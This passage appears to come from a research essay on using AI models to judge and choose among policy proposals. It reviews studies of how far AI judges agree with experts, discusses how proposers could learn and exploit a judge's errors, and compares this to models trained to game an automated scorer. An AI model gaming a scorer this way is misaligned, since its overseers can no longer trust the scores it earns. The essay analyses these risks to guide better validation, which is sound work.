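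The case for disclosing the AI's selection criteria is therefore much stronger when the AI's errors are small. If its values are badly wrong, keeping the criteria secret offers some protection, because the people writing policies won't know which harmful ones it would choose.

### How well AI models judge policy work

Several studies have compared AI judges with human experts. In *PolicyLLM*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI models mark written answers to questions about Chinese and American policies on a scale from 0 to 5. The AI's mark was within one point of the mark given by senior doctoral students in public policy 94% of the time. The average difference was 0.42 points and the correlation was 0.87. The study doesn't report how many answers this comparison covered.

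This is good agreement, but the task was easier than choosing a policy. The AI judge gave credit for key points that matched each question's reference answer, and a government choosing a new road-safety policy has no such answer to compare against. The texts were also AI models' answers to exam questions, which weren't written to exploit the judge.

Other results are mixed:

- *Sci2Pol* (2025) compared an AI judge with two human evaluators on policy briefs drawn from scientific papers. For one model's briefs, the AI's average marks were within about 3 points out of 100 of the human ones on three tasks, and slightly higher each time. There were only 10 cases per task, and similar averages don't guarantee agreement about individual briefs.
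- In *DOCKET*, a blind human check agreed with the AI judge on 86.5% of 52 pairs of claims. But two other AI judges ranked the models differently, so the study doesn't interpret its own ranking.
- *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) had GPT-4o mark AI-written answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It gave higher marks than the examining committee to every answer and largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee found, although it had the correct legal analysis. The two roughly agreed about style.

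These studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well agree with experts more often. But even excellent agreement on work that wasn't written for the judge is little evidence of how accurately it will assess work written to score well with it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why this is so for AI models trained to score well with an automated scorer. Training changes which answers the model writes, and may favour kinds that were rare or absent when researchers tested the scorer, so the accuracy they measured may not hold for the new answers.

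Proposers can change the mix of texts in the same way. Suppose an AI judge scores 94 out of 100 proposals within a point of the experts' scores, and overrates 3 of the other 6. If half the proposers learn what those 3 have in common and start writing that way, the judge will be within a point of the experts on only about 47% of proposals, even though it would still give any particular text the same score as before.

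A validation study can easily miss the problem. If 1 proposal in 1,000 is harmful and high-scoring, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A more useful test would resemble the rewriting experiments on AI reviewers, but with human writers. Researchers would pay people to write proposals that win, let them practise against the AI, and then measure how often experts agree with the AI about the resulting proposals.

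### Experiments with human proposers

There appears to be no published experiment in which people write policies for an AI that chooses among them. The closest is a study by Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), *When an AI Judges Your Work*. They asked 208 people to caption 20 pictures and paid a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. They told about half the participants that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the others that a graduate student would. Both groups knew that the captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate.

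People writing for ChatGPT wrote longer captions than the other group, averaging 251 characters compared with 229, and pasted in text about twice as often (20.1% of captions compared with 10.4%). Among captions of the same length, both the human graders and ChatGPT rated theirs lower. The human graders still gave them slightly higher marks overall, partly because they liked longer captions, but ChatGPT, the judge they were writing for, gave them lower marks. They had only one session of about 75 minutes to learn.

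Captions also leave little room for the kind of search that people worry about with policy. Two other experiments come closer in some respects. *Prompting Democracy* studies an Italian website, launched in April 2026, where people write policy proposals either alone or with an AI assistant. Users vote on the proposals, so there is no AI selector. *Effect of A.I. Evaluators on Creative Output* is a registered plan for a contest with AI or human evaluators. It will measure whether people enter and how many short promotional texts each person submits, up to ten. The results could show whether an AI selector attracts more entries, but not whether those entries exploit its errors.

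Researchers could test the menu-restricted AI directly by giving it a small, known error in its values, such as the 10% discount on drivers' time. Teams would write road policies for it over several rounds, and only some teams would see its criteria. An independent panel using the correct weights would judge every proposal. The researchers could then see whether the panel rated the informed teams' policies higher, and how many rounds passed before a team proposed lowering the speed limit everywhere.
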